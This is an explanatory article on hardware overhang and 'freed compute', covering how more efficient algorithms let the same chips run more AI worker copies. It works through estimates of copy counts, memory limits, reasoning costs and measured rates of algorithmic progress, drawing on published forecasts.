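# Hardware overhang: how more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI workers

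## What a hardware overhang is and how freed compute differs from it

A hardware overhang occurs when enough chips to run many powerful AI systems already exist by the time the software for those systems arrives. The term comes from AI forecasting, where people use it to argue about how abruptly powerful AI might appear, since one working system can quickly become many if the chips are already there. More efficient algorithms can have a similar effect without any spare chips. Suppose a company's chips run 1,000 copies of an AI model, each doing the work of one remote employee at human speed. If the company's engineers halve the computation each copy needs, the same chips can run 2,000 copies, doubling the company's AI workforce without any new hardware.

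*Freed compute* is the computing power that such an improvement releases. If the copies do AI research, 2,000 of them may find the next improvement sooner than 1,000 would have, and 4,000 may find the one after that sooner still. Or the extra copies may duplicate each other's work and wait for test results. The outcome depends largely on what the company is short of.

### Compute and what companies spend it on

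Compute is computing power, the amount of calculation that chips perform. AI companies use it in three ways. *Training compute* is used to produce the main models, as chips process enormous amounts of data and gradually adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well. *Inference compute* is used to run the finished model, and the amount needed grows with every copy and every hour of work. *Experimental compute* is used to test research ideas, often by training a small model with a changed method and checking whether it beats one without the change. The same chips can largely serve all three purposes, so a company can move them from one to another.

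An *AI worker* is one running copy of a model that does the work of a remote employee. The number of AI workers means little without their speed and the quality of their work. A thousand copies running at ten times human speed can do roughly as much work as ten thousand at human speed, and a thousand copies that each make a serious mistake every hour may be less useful than a dozen careful people.

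Better algorithms let a company get more out of each unit of compute when training a model, running it, or both. *Runtime efficiency* is the amount of AI work of a fixed quality that a unit of inference compute yields; the engineers in the example doubled it. *Training efficiency* rises when a company can train a model to a fixed level of ability with less compute. A gain in one need not carry over to the other. A method that reaches the same ability with half the training data doesn't change how much compute the model needs to run. A method that produces an equally able but smaller model from the same data reduces the compute needed for both training and running it.

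Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, say that training a model to a given level of performance is getting cheaper because hardware is getting cheaper and algorithms are improving. *Effective compute* combines the two in one number, physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency doubles, 100 chips provide as much effective compute as 200 of the same chips running the old algorithms.

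Gains from hardware and algorithms multiply, as an older example from outside AI shows. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum, cites a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology on a benchmark problem in production planning. Computers became about 43 million times faster at solving it between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware contributed a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. This is a single problem that favors algorithms, so it isn't a sound basis for estimating the rate of AI progress, but it shows that software can contribute far more than chips over the same period.

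The efficiency gains described so far let AI do the same work with less compute, whereas a *capability improvement* lets it do tasks it could not do before. The 2,000 copies in the example are exactly as good as the 1,000 were, so if no copy can design a working chip, doubling the copies will mostly produce twice as many failed designs. More attempts do help when luck plays a part and someone can check the answers. In practice, the same discovery can improve either efficiency or capability. A company that halves the cost of training a model to a given level can keep the savings, or it can spend its full old budget and get a more capable model.

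### Chips waiting for software

The idea of a hardware overhang developed when powerful AI looked far off and chips were improving on a reliable schedule. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) supposes that computing power keeps doubling according to Moore's law while the algorithms for human-like general intelligence prove "fiendishly difficult" to find. When someone writes the software, there could be a "computing overhang", meaning "tremendous amounts of cheap computing power" on which to run it. Copies could spread across the existing hardware until AIs outnumber people, and each might think thousands or millions of times faster than a human.

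They list recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own ability to make improvements, as a separate reason to expect a sudden transition. In their account, the overhang is the hardware that happens to be available already. Freed compute combines the two reasons, because the AI's own research allows the same hardware to run more AIs.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, made the overhang part of a larger argument about whether faster hardware progress is good. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a summary used by an online reading group, Bostrom reasons that more hardware progress probably means a larger overhang when machine intelligence arrives, and so a faster intelligence explosion. He lists several drawbacks: people have less time to respond, it becomes harder to limit how much hardware an AI can access, and small projects, which may care less about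 safety, get a better chance.

The most widely used definition since then comes from *Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting. There is an overhang if "enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists" by the time developers have the software. So as soon as there is one powerful AI, there are probably many. AI Impacts also describes the alternative, in which the software comes first, while the hardware to run it is still expensive. The first powerful AI then costs a lot to run and remains rare for a while.

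A little arithmetic covers both cases. Let C be the compute available for running AI and c the compute that one worker needs. The number of workers is then

N = C / c

An overhang means that N, the number of AI workers existing chips can run, is already large on the day the software arrives. If N is only 1 or 2 on that day, the first powerful AI has at most one other to work with.

In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, an earlier instalment of the same reading group, readers considered whether developers would leave that much hardware unused. One found it surprising that a project would get to human-level AI without already using a lot of hardware, given that hardware is cheap, helpful and a partial substitute for good software. Another suspected that developers had already used up any such overhang, and added that overhangs are "one-off events" in any case. A third suggested that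 an overhang could still occur if the ability to use the hardware arrived all at once, but conceded that one would then have to explain the jump.

The objection works well against idle chips but is much weaker against chips that are busy with something else. Training a large model can take far more compute than running one copy of it, so a developer who has just finished training owns hardware that could run many copies. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, the pseudonymous writer devrandom (2024) uses this to argue that the hardware that trains the first human-level language model could run millions of copies at once. On this account, an overhang doesn't require idle chips, and it grows as developers use more compute for training.

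### Compute that keeps coming free

A stock of available chips produces one jump in the number of AI workers. Once workers occupy all the chips, the overhang is gone, and further growth needs either more chips or workers that each use less compute. In the formula above, buying chips raises C, while more efficient algorithms free compute by lowering c, which can happen repeatedly. If c halves three times, the same hardware can run 8,000 workers instead of the original 1,000.

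The LessWrong wiki comes closest to this when it defines a computing overhang as a situation where new algorithms exploit existing computing power "far more efficiently than before". But that definition describes a single leap from bad algorithms to good ones. Gains in AI have come from a series of separate inventions, some large and many small, and each frees some compute even if none was idle before. A company with every chip in use still gains workers each time c falls.

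This is also why AI that starts out rare and expensive need not stay that way. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI that takes up a significant fraction of the world's computing power might discover algorithms and chip designs that soon allow a thousand smarter-than-human AIs. As evidence that there is room for such gains, the page compares a modern data centre, which draws as much electricity as a small city, with a human being, who runs on about as much as a large light bulb. The comparison is suggestive, but part of the gap between brains and data centres lies in the hardware, and no algorithm can close that part on existing chips.

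The most ambitious claim about freed compute is that it could sustain an acceleration by itself. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that even if hardware stayed constant from the day AI can fully automate AI research, software progress alone could plausibly make AI advance faster and faster, in what is called a *software intelligence explosion*. A stock of waiting chips could give this process an initial boost, but after that it would depend on efficiency gains and capability improvements.

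### Room to scale up training

People also use "overhang" to mean unused capacity for larger training runs, rather than for more workers. If governments halted the largest training runs for five years while factories kept making chips, developers could jump straight to runs many times larger than any before once the halt ended. Several years of progress might then arrive in a few months, and the result could be one much more capable model rather than many copies of an existing one.

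The LessWrong post *Taboo “compute overhang”* recommends, as the best candidate for an official definition, that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. It reports that researchers use several different definitions, and that the author's friends also gave different answers when asked what the term meant. Their most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post rejects this definition as useless because, with arbitrarily good methods, human-level AI could be trained on very little hardware. A claim about hardware is therefore informative only if it specifies a level of algorithmic progress. The post's main advice is to avoid the term or define it every time.

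One reader of the post pointed out that the proposed definition has little to do with Bostrom's use of the term, which concerned how fast things move once human-level AI exists. The reader suggested separate definitions for before and after that point. Before human-level AI, an overhang would mean that some algorithm could reach that level before training runs reach their largest feasible size. Afterwards, it would mean the gap between the intelligence that the first human-level AI gets from its training compute and what better designs could get from the same amount. This gap is close to the room for efficiency gains, but it measures how smart one AI could become, while the formula above counts workers.

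The confusion matters in practice because people have based policy on the word "overhang". If Anyone Builds It describes an argument that AI should be built as fast as possible, because if the smartest AIs always need most of the world's hardware, no single breakthrough can suddenly release thousands of them. By the website's account, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used this argument in 2023 to justify moving fast, and then set out to build far more computing hardware. Even if that was inconsistent, it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Freed compute does weaken the argument, because using all the hardware today prevents a stock of idle chips but doesn't prevent later algorithms from running many more AIs on the same chips.

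From here on, "hardware overhang" means the stock of chips that can run powerful AI when the software arrives, and "freed compute" means the continuing gains from efficiency. Room to scale up training is a separate subject that comes up mainly in the debate about pauses.

### What it means for compute to be the constraint

Freed compute only matters if a lack of compute was limiting something. The claim that "compute is the constraint" can mean two things, and freed compute looks much more useful under one meaning than the other.

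They may mean that compute limits how many AI workers can run. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a version of this, in which developers can deploy a capability only if the available infrastructure supports the compute it requires. With a physical headroom of 8 (in effect, capacity relative to need), infrastructure stays ahead of the software throughout. With a headroom of 0.75, the limit takes effect before human-level AI and delays both that and superintelligence. These are assumed values in a simulation, but they fit the two cases that AI Impacts distinguishes. When compute is what limits the number of workers, halving the compute each one needs increases that number as much as doubling the chips would.

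They may also mean that compute limits how many experiments the workers can do. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) distinguishes the speedup that a more efficient algorithm gives on fixed hardware from the effect of more hardware on algorithmic progress. More hardware speeds up that progress because researchers can run more experiments, and a wider range of them, in a given time. A thousand extra researchers are much less useful if they have nothing to run their tests on.

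Suppose the company from the opening example has 100 units of compute and uses 40 for training, 40 to run its 1,000 AI researchers and 20 for their experiments. Halving the compute needed to run each researcher frees 20 units, which the company can use for more researchers or more experiments.

| | Running researchers | AI researchers | Experiments | Experimental compute per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
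| Before the improvement | 40 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.02 |
| Freed compute goes to researchers | 40 | 2,000 | 20 | 0.01 |
| Freed compute goes to experiments | 20 | 1,000 | 40 | 0.04 |

The numbers are invented, and they leave out that the same improvement might also reduce the compute some experiments need. In the second row, doubling the number of researchers halves the compute each one has for experiments. Research still speeds up if the company was short of ideas, code and analysis, but if its researchers were already waiting for test results, they wait longer. Economists call an input the *binding constraint* if increasing it would raise output while increasing the others would do little. If experiments are the binding constraint, the company should keep its headcount at 1,000 and use the freed chips to run more experiments.

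## How many AI workers existing chips can run

Developers can run many copies of the first human-level AI right away if they lacked only the software until then, because hardware will have had time to become cheap. If slow chips held them back, copies will stay rare until better hardware is available.

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, developed this argument while examining a popular forecast. Several AI researchers, Hans Moravec and Ray Solomonoff among them, had predicted human-level AI largely from the trend in hardware. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of the talk that he and Shulman gave, Sandberg breaks the prediction into three steps:

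1. Moore's law will make processors as powerful as a human brain cheap, for example by 2040.
2. Within 30 years of that, cheap hardware will lead to human-level AI.
3. Human-level AI will lead to an intelligence explosion, which puts the explosion at 2070 or earlier.

Sandberg finds the first step pretty plausible and the third moderately so, partly because people can copy a skilled AI and run it fast. Critics usually attack the second step, since having a powerful computer doesn't mean knowing how to write an AI for it. His own evidence partly supports them, since hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, yet AI had not improved nearly as much. If AI progress depends on rare inventions, it will be slow and hard to predict, and hardware will keep getting cheaper in the meantime.

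The size of the overhang then depends on how long the software takes to arrive. Suppose a given sum buys twice as much computing power every two years, and the software arrives twenty years after that sum could first buy enough hardware to run one human-level AI. The same sum would by then buy enough to run about 1,000 of them. Sandberg concludes that optimists about software should expect an early intelligence explosion that at first grows only as fast as hardware does, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. He thinks it is hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth explosion.

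In Sandberg's hardware-limited case, the first human-level AI runs on something like the largest computer its developers can afford, so they have little hardware left to run copies. That doesn't fit language models. Their developers need their largest computers for training and, as devrandom argues, can run many copies on them afterwards. The number of copies depends on how much compute training takes relative to running one copy.

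### From one training run to half a million copies

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word. A model's *parameters* are the internal numbers that training adjusts. To process one token, the chips perform roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or two operations per parameter. Training takes about three times as much. After processing the text, the chips also work backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, and this second pass costs about twice as much as the first. That gives two standard approximations:

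training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

running compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

When we divide the compute used to train a model by the compute needed to generate one token, the number of parameters cancels out. The compute that trained a model can therefore generate about three times as many tokens as were in the training data.

Suppose a company trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days. Over the next 90 days, the same chips could generate 45 trillion tokens, or about 5.8 million per second. If each copy of the model produces 10 tokens a second, the chips could run about 580,000 copies. If a better algorithm halves the compute needed for each token, they could run nearly 1.2 million.

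*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of a very rapid transition to superhuman AI, treats 500 words a second as 50 times the speed of human thinking. By that standard, ten tokens a second is roughly human speed. It is much harder to say whether a copy that produces words at human speed also completes work at human speed.

The figure of 580,000 is based on the generous assumption that chips are as efficient at running AI models as at training them. Dean estimates that chips achieve 30% of their theoretical peak across a company's whole compute budget, but only about 10% when serving customers, whose requests are hard to group together. If training gets 30% and running gets 10%, the count falls to about 190,000. A company that runs the copies for its own research may be able to group the work better and get more than 10%.

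The chips also have to be available after training. A company that owns its chips can switch them from training to running the model, but one that rented them for a single training run has to pay again, and may have already spent its whole budget. Investors would probably be eager to pay for more chips if the model could do the work of skilled employees, so a shortage of money seems more likely to delay the copies than to prevent them.

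The number of parameters cancels out, so a larger model doesn't by itself mean fewer copies, as long as the developer had the compute to train it. Forethought expects the number of copies to grow with the size of training runs. Under the usual rule for dividing a training budget, a developer with 100 times as much compute should make the model 10 times larger and train it on 10 times as much data. Each copy then needs 10 times as much compute to run, so the developer can run 10 times as many copies.

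Reaching hundreds of millions of copies requires much bolder assumptions. Suppose training takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations and a human-level AI needs 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second to run. The training compute could then run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year. At 10 tokens a second, this implies the equivalent of 33 quadrillion training tokens, over 2,000 times as many as in the example above. Expecting that many copies therefore means expecting training compute to grow far more than the compute needed to run the trained model.

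### A formula for the number of workers

In the earlier formula, N = C / c, better algorithms lowered c. To track them separately, let c stay fixed at the compute that one worker needs at the starting efficiency, and let A be runtime efficiency relative to the start, so that A is 1 today and 2 once it has doubled. With K as the inference compute available for workers, the formula becomes

N = A · K / c

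The compute each worker needs, c, depends on the assumed speed and quality of its work. Workers that run at ten times human speed each need at least ten times as much compute as workers that run at human speed, so the same chips can run at most a tenth as many.

Estimates of K can be too high if they ignore companies' other uses for their chips. In Dean's projection for 2026, a leading AI company uses 40% of its compute for training and 4% for running AIs that help with research. If running the 580,000 copies would take all the training chips, the 4% share is enough for about 58,000. Dean expects these AIs to be far more capable in 2027 but their share to reach only 6%, because a larger share would leave too little compute for their experiments.

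K could also be larger than a single company's stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that much of the world's AI compute is outside the leading companies. Smaller developers, people running freely available models, and companies running recommender systems probably use a good part of it. A company with a valuable enough AI worker could try to rent some of those chips, though it would have to outbid their current users. Two estimates that make the same assumptions about AI can therefore differ by a factor of ten or more, depending on which chips they count as "existing chips".

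### What the published counts assume

Forethought's estimate is close to the worked example. In early 2025, Forethought said that the compute used to train a frontier model could run "probably hundreds of thousands" of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. It expected that number to reach many millions within a few years if efficiency gains go towards running more copies rather than running each one faster.

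Dean considers one company and only the 6% of its compute that runs AI researchers. For the end of 2027, his summary gives about 1 million copies at 50 times human speed, but his detailed table has 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, roughly half as much work in total. The larger problem is that both figures assume AI research speeds up so much during 2027 that the company's best model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion while becoming vastly superhuman. The figures therefore depend on an extremely fast rise in A, so we can't use them as evidence that such a rise will happen.

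*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* starts with 30,000 AIs that match top experts and think at 30 times human speed. It then considers a million-fold increase in effective compute, using Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that this might yield 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast. The extra copies and speed together account for a factor of 4,000. The remaining factor of 250 in effect goes into making each copy more capable.

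Another approach ignores training and starts from the work. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), published by the research group Epoch AI, divides the number of tokens that AIs process each day by the number that a human worker effectively processes in a day of reading, thinking and writing. The text gives 7 million digital workers, while the abstract says OpenAI has enough inference compute for "tens of millions". Both figures apply only to tasks that AI can already do, and they measure how many workers the chips could support rather than how many agents companies actually run.

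In *Compute as People*, Milkweed reaches a similar figure by comparing what AI companies charge for tokens with the cost of running an H100, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit of AI compute. The comparison suggests that an H100 can do an hour of expert labour in half an hour, again only on tasks that models already solve. Milkweed estimates that the world had about 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2024, which would do the work of at most 8 million people at any moment. Dean estimates 8.5 million for the same date, and using that figure instead would raise the maximum to 17 million people.

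The table's fourth column multiplies the number of copies by their speed to give the number of human-speed workers that would produce the same amount of thinking. It does not adjust for quality.

| Estimate | Chips | Copies and speed | Human-speed equivalent | Quality assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, early 2025 | Enough to train a frontier model | Hundreds of thousands at about 10 words a second | Hundreds of thousands | Frontier models of the time |
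| Dean, end of 2027 | 6% of a leading company's compute | 600,000 to 1 million at about 40 to 50 times human speed | About 25 to 50 million | Superintelligent |
| *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, at the start | Fixed hardware | 30,000 at 30 times human speed | 900,000 | Top human experts |
| The same, after a million-fold gain | The same hardware | 30 million at 120 times human speed | 3.6 billion | Superintelligent |
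| Denain and colleagues | OpenAI's inference compute | Not counted separately | 7 million, or tens of millions | Only tasks AI can already do |
| Milkweed | About 4 million H100 equivalents | Not counted separately | At most 8 million | Only tasks AI can already do |

These numbers shouldn't be averaged, because they describe different kinds of worker. The estimates of 7 and 8 million are for present-day models, which can do some of an employee's tasks but can't replace the employee. Dean's number is for AI workers that can do everything, and no such workers exist. An AI can also run day and night, which is about four times the hours of a person with a 40-hour week, so 100,000 copies at human speed can work the hours of about 400,000 employees.

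Even the lower figures would be large for AI research. *Counting AGIs*, a LessWrong post, estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of human researchers have driven current progress in AI capabilities. The 58,000 copies from the budget example would be a larger workforce if each copy were as good as one of those researchers.

### Memory, speed and long documents

The number of copies of a model that a chip can run depends on its memory as well as its operations per second. To generate each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, along with the *KV cache*, which stores intermediate results for the text that a copy is working on. Copies on the same chip can share one set of parameters, so the chip reads them once and generates a token for every copy. But each copy needs its own cache, and the caches eventually fill the memory.

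Dean calculates how many copies of a model could run on a hypothetical 2027 inference chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory, which it can read at 720 terabytes per second. A model with 10 trillion parameters, stored compactly, takes up 5 terabytes. Setting aside some space for other purposes leaves 11 terabytes for caches. That is enough for 440 copies if each is working with 20,000 tokens of text. The chip must read about 16 terabytes to generate one token for every copy, so each copy produces 45 tokens a second. A thousand such chips would run 440,000 copies.

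The company could instead run fewer, faster workers. In Dean's other example, the same thousand chips form 100 groups of ten, and each group runs only ten copies. That makes 1,000 copies, each producing 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy is 30 times as fast, but total output falls from nearly 20 million tokens a second to about 1.35 million. A company will therefore want faster copies mainly when one step of the work has to wait for another.

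Long documents also reduce the number of copies a chip can hold. Each copy in the first example uses about 25 gigabytes for 20,000 tokens, or about 15,000 words. An AI worker on a large software project may need to keep ten times as much text available. If its cache grows in proportion, the chip holds 44 copies instead of 440, and the thousand chips run 44,000. Engineers can reduce the memory each copy needs by compressing the cache or by having the AI look up documents as needed. Both raise A in the formula without shrinking the model.

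Memory also affects how we should measure the growth of K. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the combined memory bandwidth of AI chips, meaning the rate at which they can read from memory, had reached 70 million terabytes per second by March 2026 and was growing 4.1-fold a year. If we scale up Dean's first example to that total, the world's AI chips could run about 43 million copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model at 45 tokens a second. That is an upper bound for this model and length of text, since it assumes that every AI chip runs this model and ignores the time lost when many smaller chips share the work.

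Growth in operations per second can understate growth in the number of AI workers that chips can run. Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Models that think for a long time

All the counts that start from training compute assume that a copy producing words at human speed does about as much work as a human. Newer models make this doubtful, because many write long chains of reasoning before they answer and often do much better when developers let them reason for longer. A worker that writes 100 tokens of reasoning for every useful token needs about 100 times as much compute for the same output. The chips that run 580,000 copies would then produce only about as much finished work as 5,800 copies that answer directly.

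Forethought considers the more extreme possibility that the first AI systems able to do all the work of AI research will need to think for thousands of seconds to do what a human expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. That is the low end of the *Counting AGIs* estimate of how many human researchers are behind current progress, so a company could run ten million copies and have little more research capacity than the field has today.

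At the same ratio, the 580,000 copies in the worked example would do the work of a few hundred experts at most. In the formula, this makes c thousands of times larger than the compute needed to generate text at human speed. This correction is larger than any of those for utilisation, memory or the company's budget, and nobody can measure it yet for an AI that does every part of a researcher's job.

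The ratio doesn't have to stay that high. Halving the amount of reasoning a model needs to reach the same result would double A, as would halving the cost of each token. It would take between eleven and twelve such doublings to make up for a factor of 3,000. Forethought expects the cost to fall after the first such systems appear, and thinks AI will soon contribute far more cognitive labour to AI research than people do.

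The computing power needed also varies from task to task. An AI may write a routine test program faster than an expert but need hours of reasoning to choose a promising experiment. A company can save the long reasoning for difficult problems and give people the work that AI does worst. As Forethought notes, if AI can do 95% of the tasks in AI research, human researchers can concentrate on the other 5%, which then get 20 times as much human effort.

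The same chips may therefore support several kinds of workforce. A company might run millions of copies that do simple work quickly, or a few thousand that think long enough to match the best experts. By the time its chips can run millions of expert-level workers, they may also be able to run a small number of newer models that think as long about each problem as those few thousand did. These newer models could be far more capable than any human expert.

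## How fast algorithms free compute, and which gains count

A better algorithm increases the number of workers, N = A · K / c, only if it raises runtime efficiency, A. But most published measurements of algorithmic progress track the compute needed to train a model. To estimate how fast A grows, we need to know how fast training compute is falling and how much of that reduction carries over to running the model.

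### Ways to run more copies on the same chips

Some methods require a new training run. The most direct is to train a smaller model on more text. Halving the number of parameters lets the same chips run about twice as many copies. The developer does the extra training once, and the smaller model then uses less compute for every token.

*Distillation* also produces a smaller model, by training it on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review by Anson Ho, gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. The same chips can run about 1.7 times as many copies of a model that size. Training compute fell 33-fold, and using that figure for the growth in workers would overstate it by a factor of 20.

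A *mixture-of-experts* model divides most of its parameters into groups, and a small routing component picks a few groups for each token. A model with 600 billion parameters that uses only 40 billion per token needs about as many operations per token as an ordinary model with 40 billion. All 600 billion still have to fit in memory, so the design suits a company that spreads one model over many chips and runs many copies at once.

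Other methods work on a model that already exists, so they free compute as soon as the engineers finish. One is lower-precision arithmetic. Developers often train with 16 bits per parameter and can then round to 8 or 4 bits, usually with little loss of quality. Dean's hypothetical chip, which held 440 copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model, stored each parameter in 4 bits. With 8 bits, the parameters would take up 10 terabytes instead of 5, and only about 240 copies would fit. Rounding again to 2 bits would add only 100 copies to the 440, even if the model still worked, because by then the caches take up most of the memory.

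In *speculative decoding*, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping everything before the first mistake. The chip then reads the large model's parameters once for several tokens, and with the right checking rule the quality of the output stays the same. The large model needs no retraining, but someone has to supply the small one. Checking drafted tokens that turn out to be wrong uses extra arithmetic. A chip already running hundreds of copies has little arithmetic to spare, so this method mostly makes a company's AI workers faster and does less to increase how many it can run.

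Better memory handling does more to increase the number of workers. If a thousand copies start from the same instructions, the chips can store the intermediate results for those instructions once. Software can also assign memory in small blocks as each copy needs it, so no copy reserves space it never uses. Designs in which parts of the model share a single cache can save even more memory, but the model usually has to be trained with them.

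### From cheaper training to more workers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a more efficient model, because it beats GPT-4.5 on a range of tests and OpenAI probably used less compute to train it. We can't tell from this comparison which model needs less compute to run.

If a discovery lets a company train an equally good model on half as much text, the model is still the same size, so chips that ran 1,000 workers still run 1,000. But the company can turn the saving into more workers by using as much training compute as before to train a smaller model for longer. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites a 2023 estimate by Epoch AI's Villalobos and Atkinson that developers can cut inference compute about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much training compute. At that rate, doubling training efficiency lets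 the company cut the compute each worker needs by a factor of 1.4 to 2, so the same chips can run 1,400 to 2,000 workers. This has a limit, because a model can be too small to do the job however long it trains.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It also has about 20 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, so it needs less than an eighth of the compute per token. Better training methods made the model more capable while reducing the compute needed to run it.

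Training efficiency can also rise while models take more compute to run. Epoch AI lists an estimate that the first reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain in training-compute efficiency on science and mathematics tests. But these models write long chains of reasoning. If a model needs a tenth of the training compute but writes five times as many tokens, the same chips run a fifth as many workers.

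For this reason, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat training and inference efficiency separately in their model of AI research. Gains in either can help researchers find gains in the other.

### Measured rates

Chess provides an early direct measurement of how much better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run a program. In 1997, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, the LessWrong writer hippke found that the modern program Stockfish plays at the same level on a 1994 personal computer chip, so an ordinary computer could have matched Deep Blue three years earlier if someone had written the software. Modern algorithms needed about a hundredth of the compute that older ones did, a saving equal to ten years of hardware progress. But chess programs based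 on neural networks lost more strength on slow hardware, which is a reason not to assume a similar gain for language models.

A 2013 survey by Katja Grace looked at several decades of progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and other fields. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports her finding that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. She considered this estimate optimistic, partly because people are more likely to notice and measure problems where progress is fast.

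*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) is the usual starting point for language models. It compares how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predict text, taking into account each model's size, training data and date. Improvement that size and data don't explain counts as algorithmic. On this measure, the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.7-fold gain each year.

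Researchers making these estimates sometimes assume that every company has equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. Ho, who made that assumption in one of his papers, writes in the Epoch AI review that correcting it might lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

Models master most benchmarks within a few years, so no single test covers a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) get around this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by using results from many tests to place models and benchmarks on one scale. Their main estimate is that the training compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, with a range of twofold to 50-fold across families of models. Two other methods in the paper give about 10-fold and 20-fold.

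The highest of the prominent estimates comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looks at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it fits a line over time through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. It estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level falls 16- to 60-fold a year.

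Ho reviewed these and other estimates, and his best guess is a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. He adds that his guess might change from day to day.

### Training GPT-2 again

GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, is small enough that hobbyists can now train it, so its training cost is easier to track than a frontier model's. Cunningham and colleagues state that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's text prediction by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which would mean that training efficiency doubled about every nine months. They give the figure in a footnote, without a source or a breakdown.

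Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds a much smaller gain using the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed level of text prediction as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. The chips never change, so faster hardware can't contribute. The starting program from early 2024 took 45 minutes, and by February 2026 the record was 95.2 seconds, as *Aster* (2026) reports. Almost all of this 28-fold improvement came from needing fewer operations, and only a factor of about 1.1 came from using the chips better.

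Gundlach takes the contest as a proxy for all the progress since 2019, which makes the gain 1.6-fold a year. Better data, and better use of it, might raise the total from about 30-fold to 300-fold, or roughly 2.2-fold a year. Even 300-fold is less than half of the 700-fold figure. The annual rate depends heavily on the start date. Counted from the contest's start, the contestants' 28-fold improvement took about two years, which is more than fivefold a year. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the time had fallen from 45 minutes to 3 by January 2025, and then it barely moved for half a year. The fast start may mean that many people were applying known ideas to a problem that nobody had optimized before.

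It is also unclear how much of this would help with a large model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, warns that what matters in training a model with 124 million parameters is probably very different from what matters at 100 billion or more. Gundlach found similar gains for somewhat larger models in the contest, but the contest's founder doesn't expect some of the tricks to work at larger scales.

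### Gains that depend on scale

The estimates disagree partly because the same invention can save very different amounts of compute in small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which Gundlach co-wrote, tested this by retraining older designs with and without particular improvements. The most important comparison is between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, which it replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10<sup>15</sup> training operations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>, so over that range its advantage grew about 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute.

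Someone who kept training at the smaller scale would have gained a factor of 6.3 from the transformer only once, while someone who increased their compute every year would have seen efficiency rise every year, even if nobody had invented anything new.

According to Tadepalli, the experiments imply that algorithmic efficiency at the frontier rose 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.2-fold a year. Changes that work better at larger scale contribute a factor of 2,700, mostly from the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. The remaining factor of about 2.6 doesn't depend on scale and amounts to only 9% a year over the eleven years.

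These figures rest on a long extrapolation. The largest experiments used 10<sup>18</sup> operations, and the frontier figure is for 10<sup>23</sup>, a hundred thousand times as many. The experiments also left out improvements in data and in the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Still, they show that if a company stops adding compute, it won't necessarily progress at the historical rate.

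Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with two formulas. The usual assumption is that capability C equals algorithmic quality times training compute, C = A<sub>T</sub> × T, so better algorithms always help. In an extreme alternative, C = min(A<sub>T</sub>, T) × T. With T fixed at 100, raising A<sub>T</sub> from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 200 adds nothing unless the company also gets more compute.

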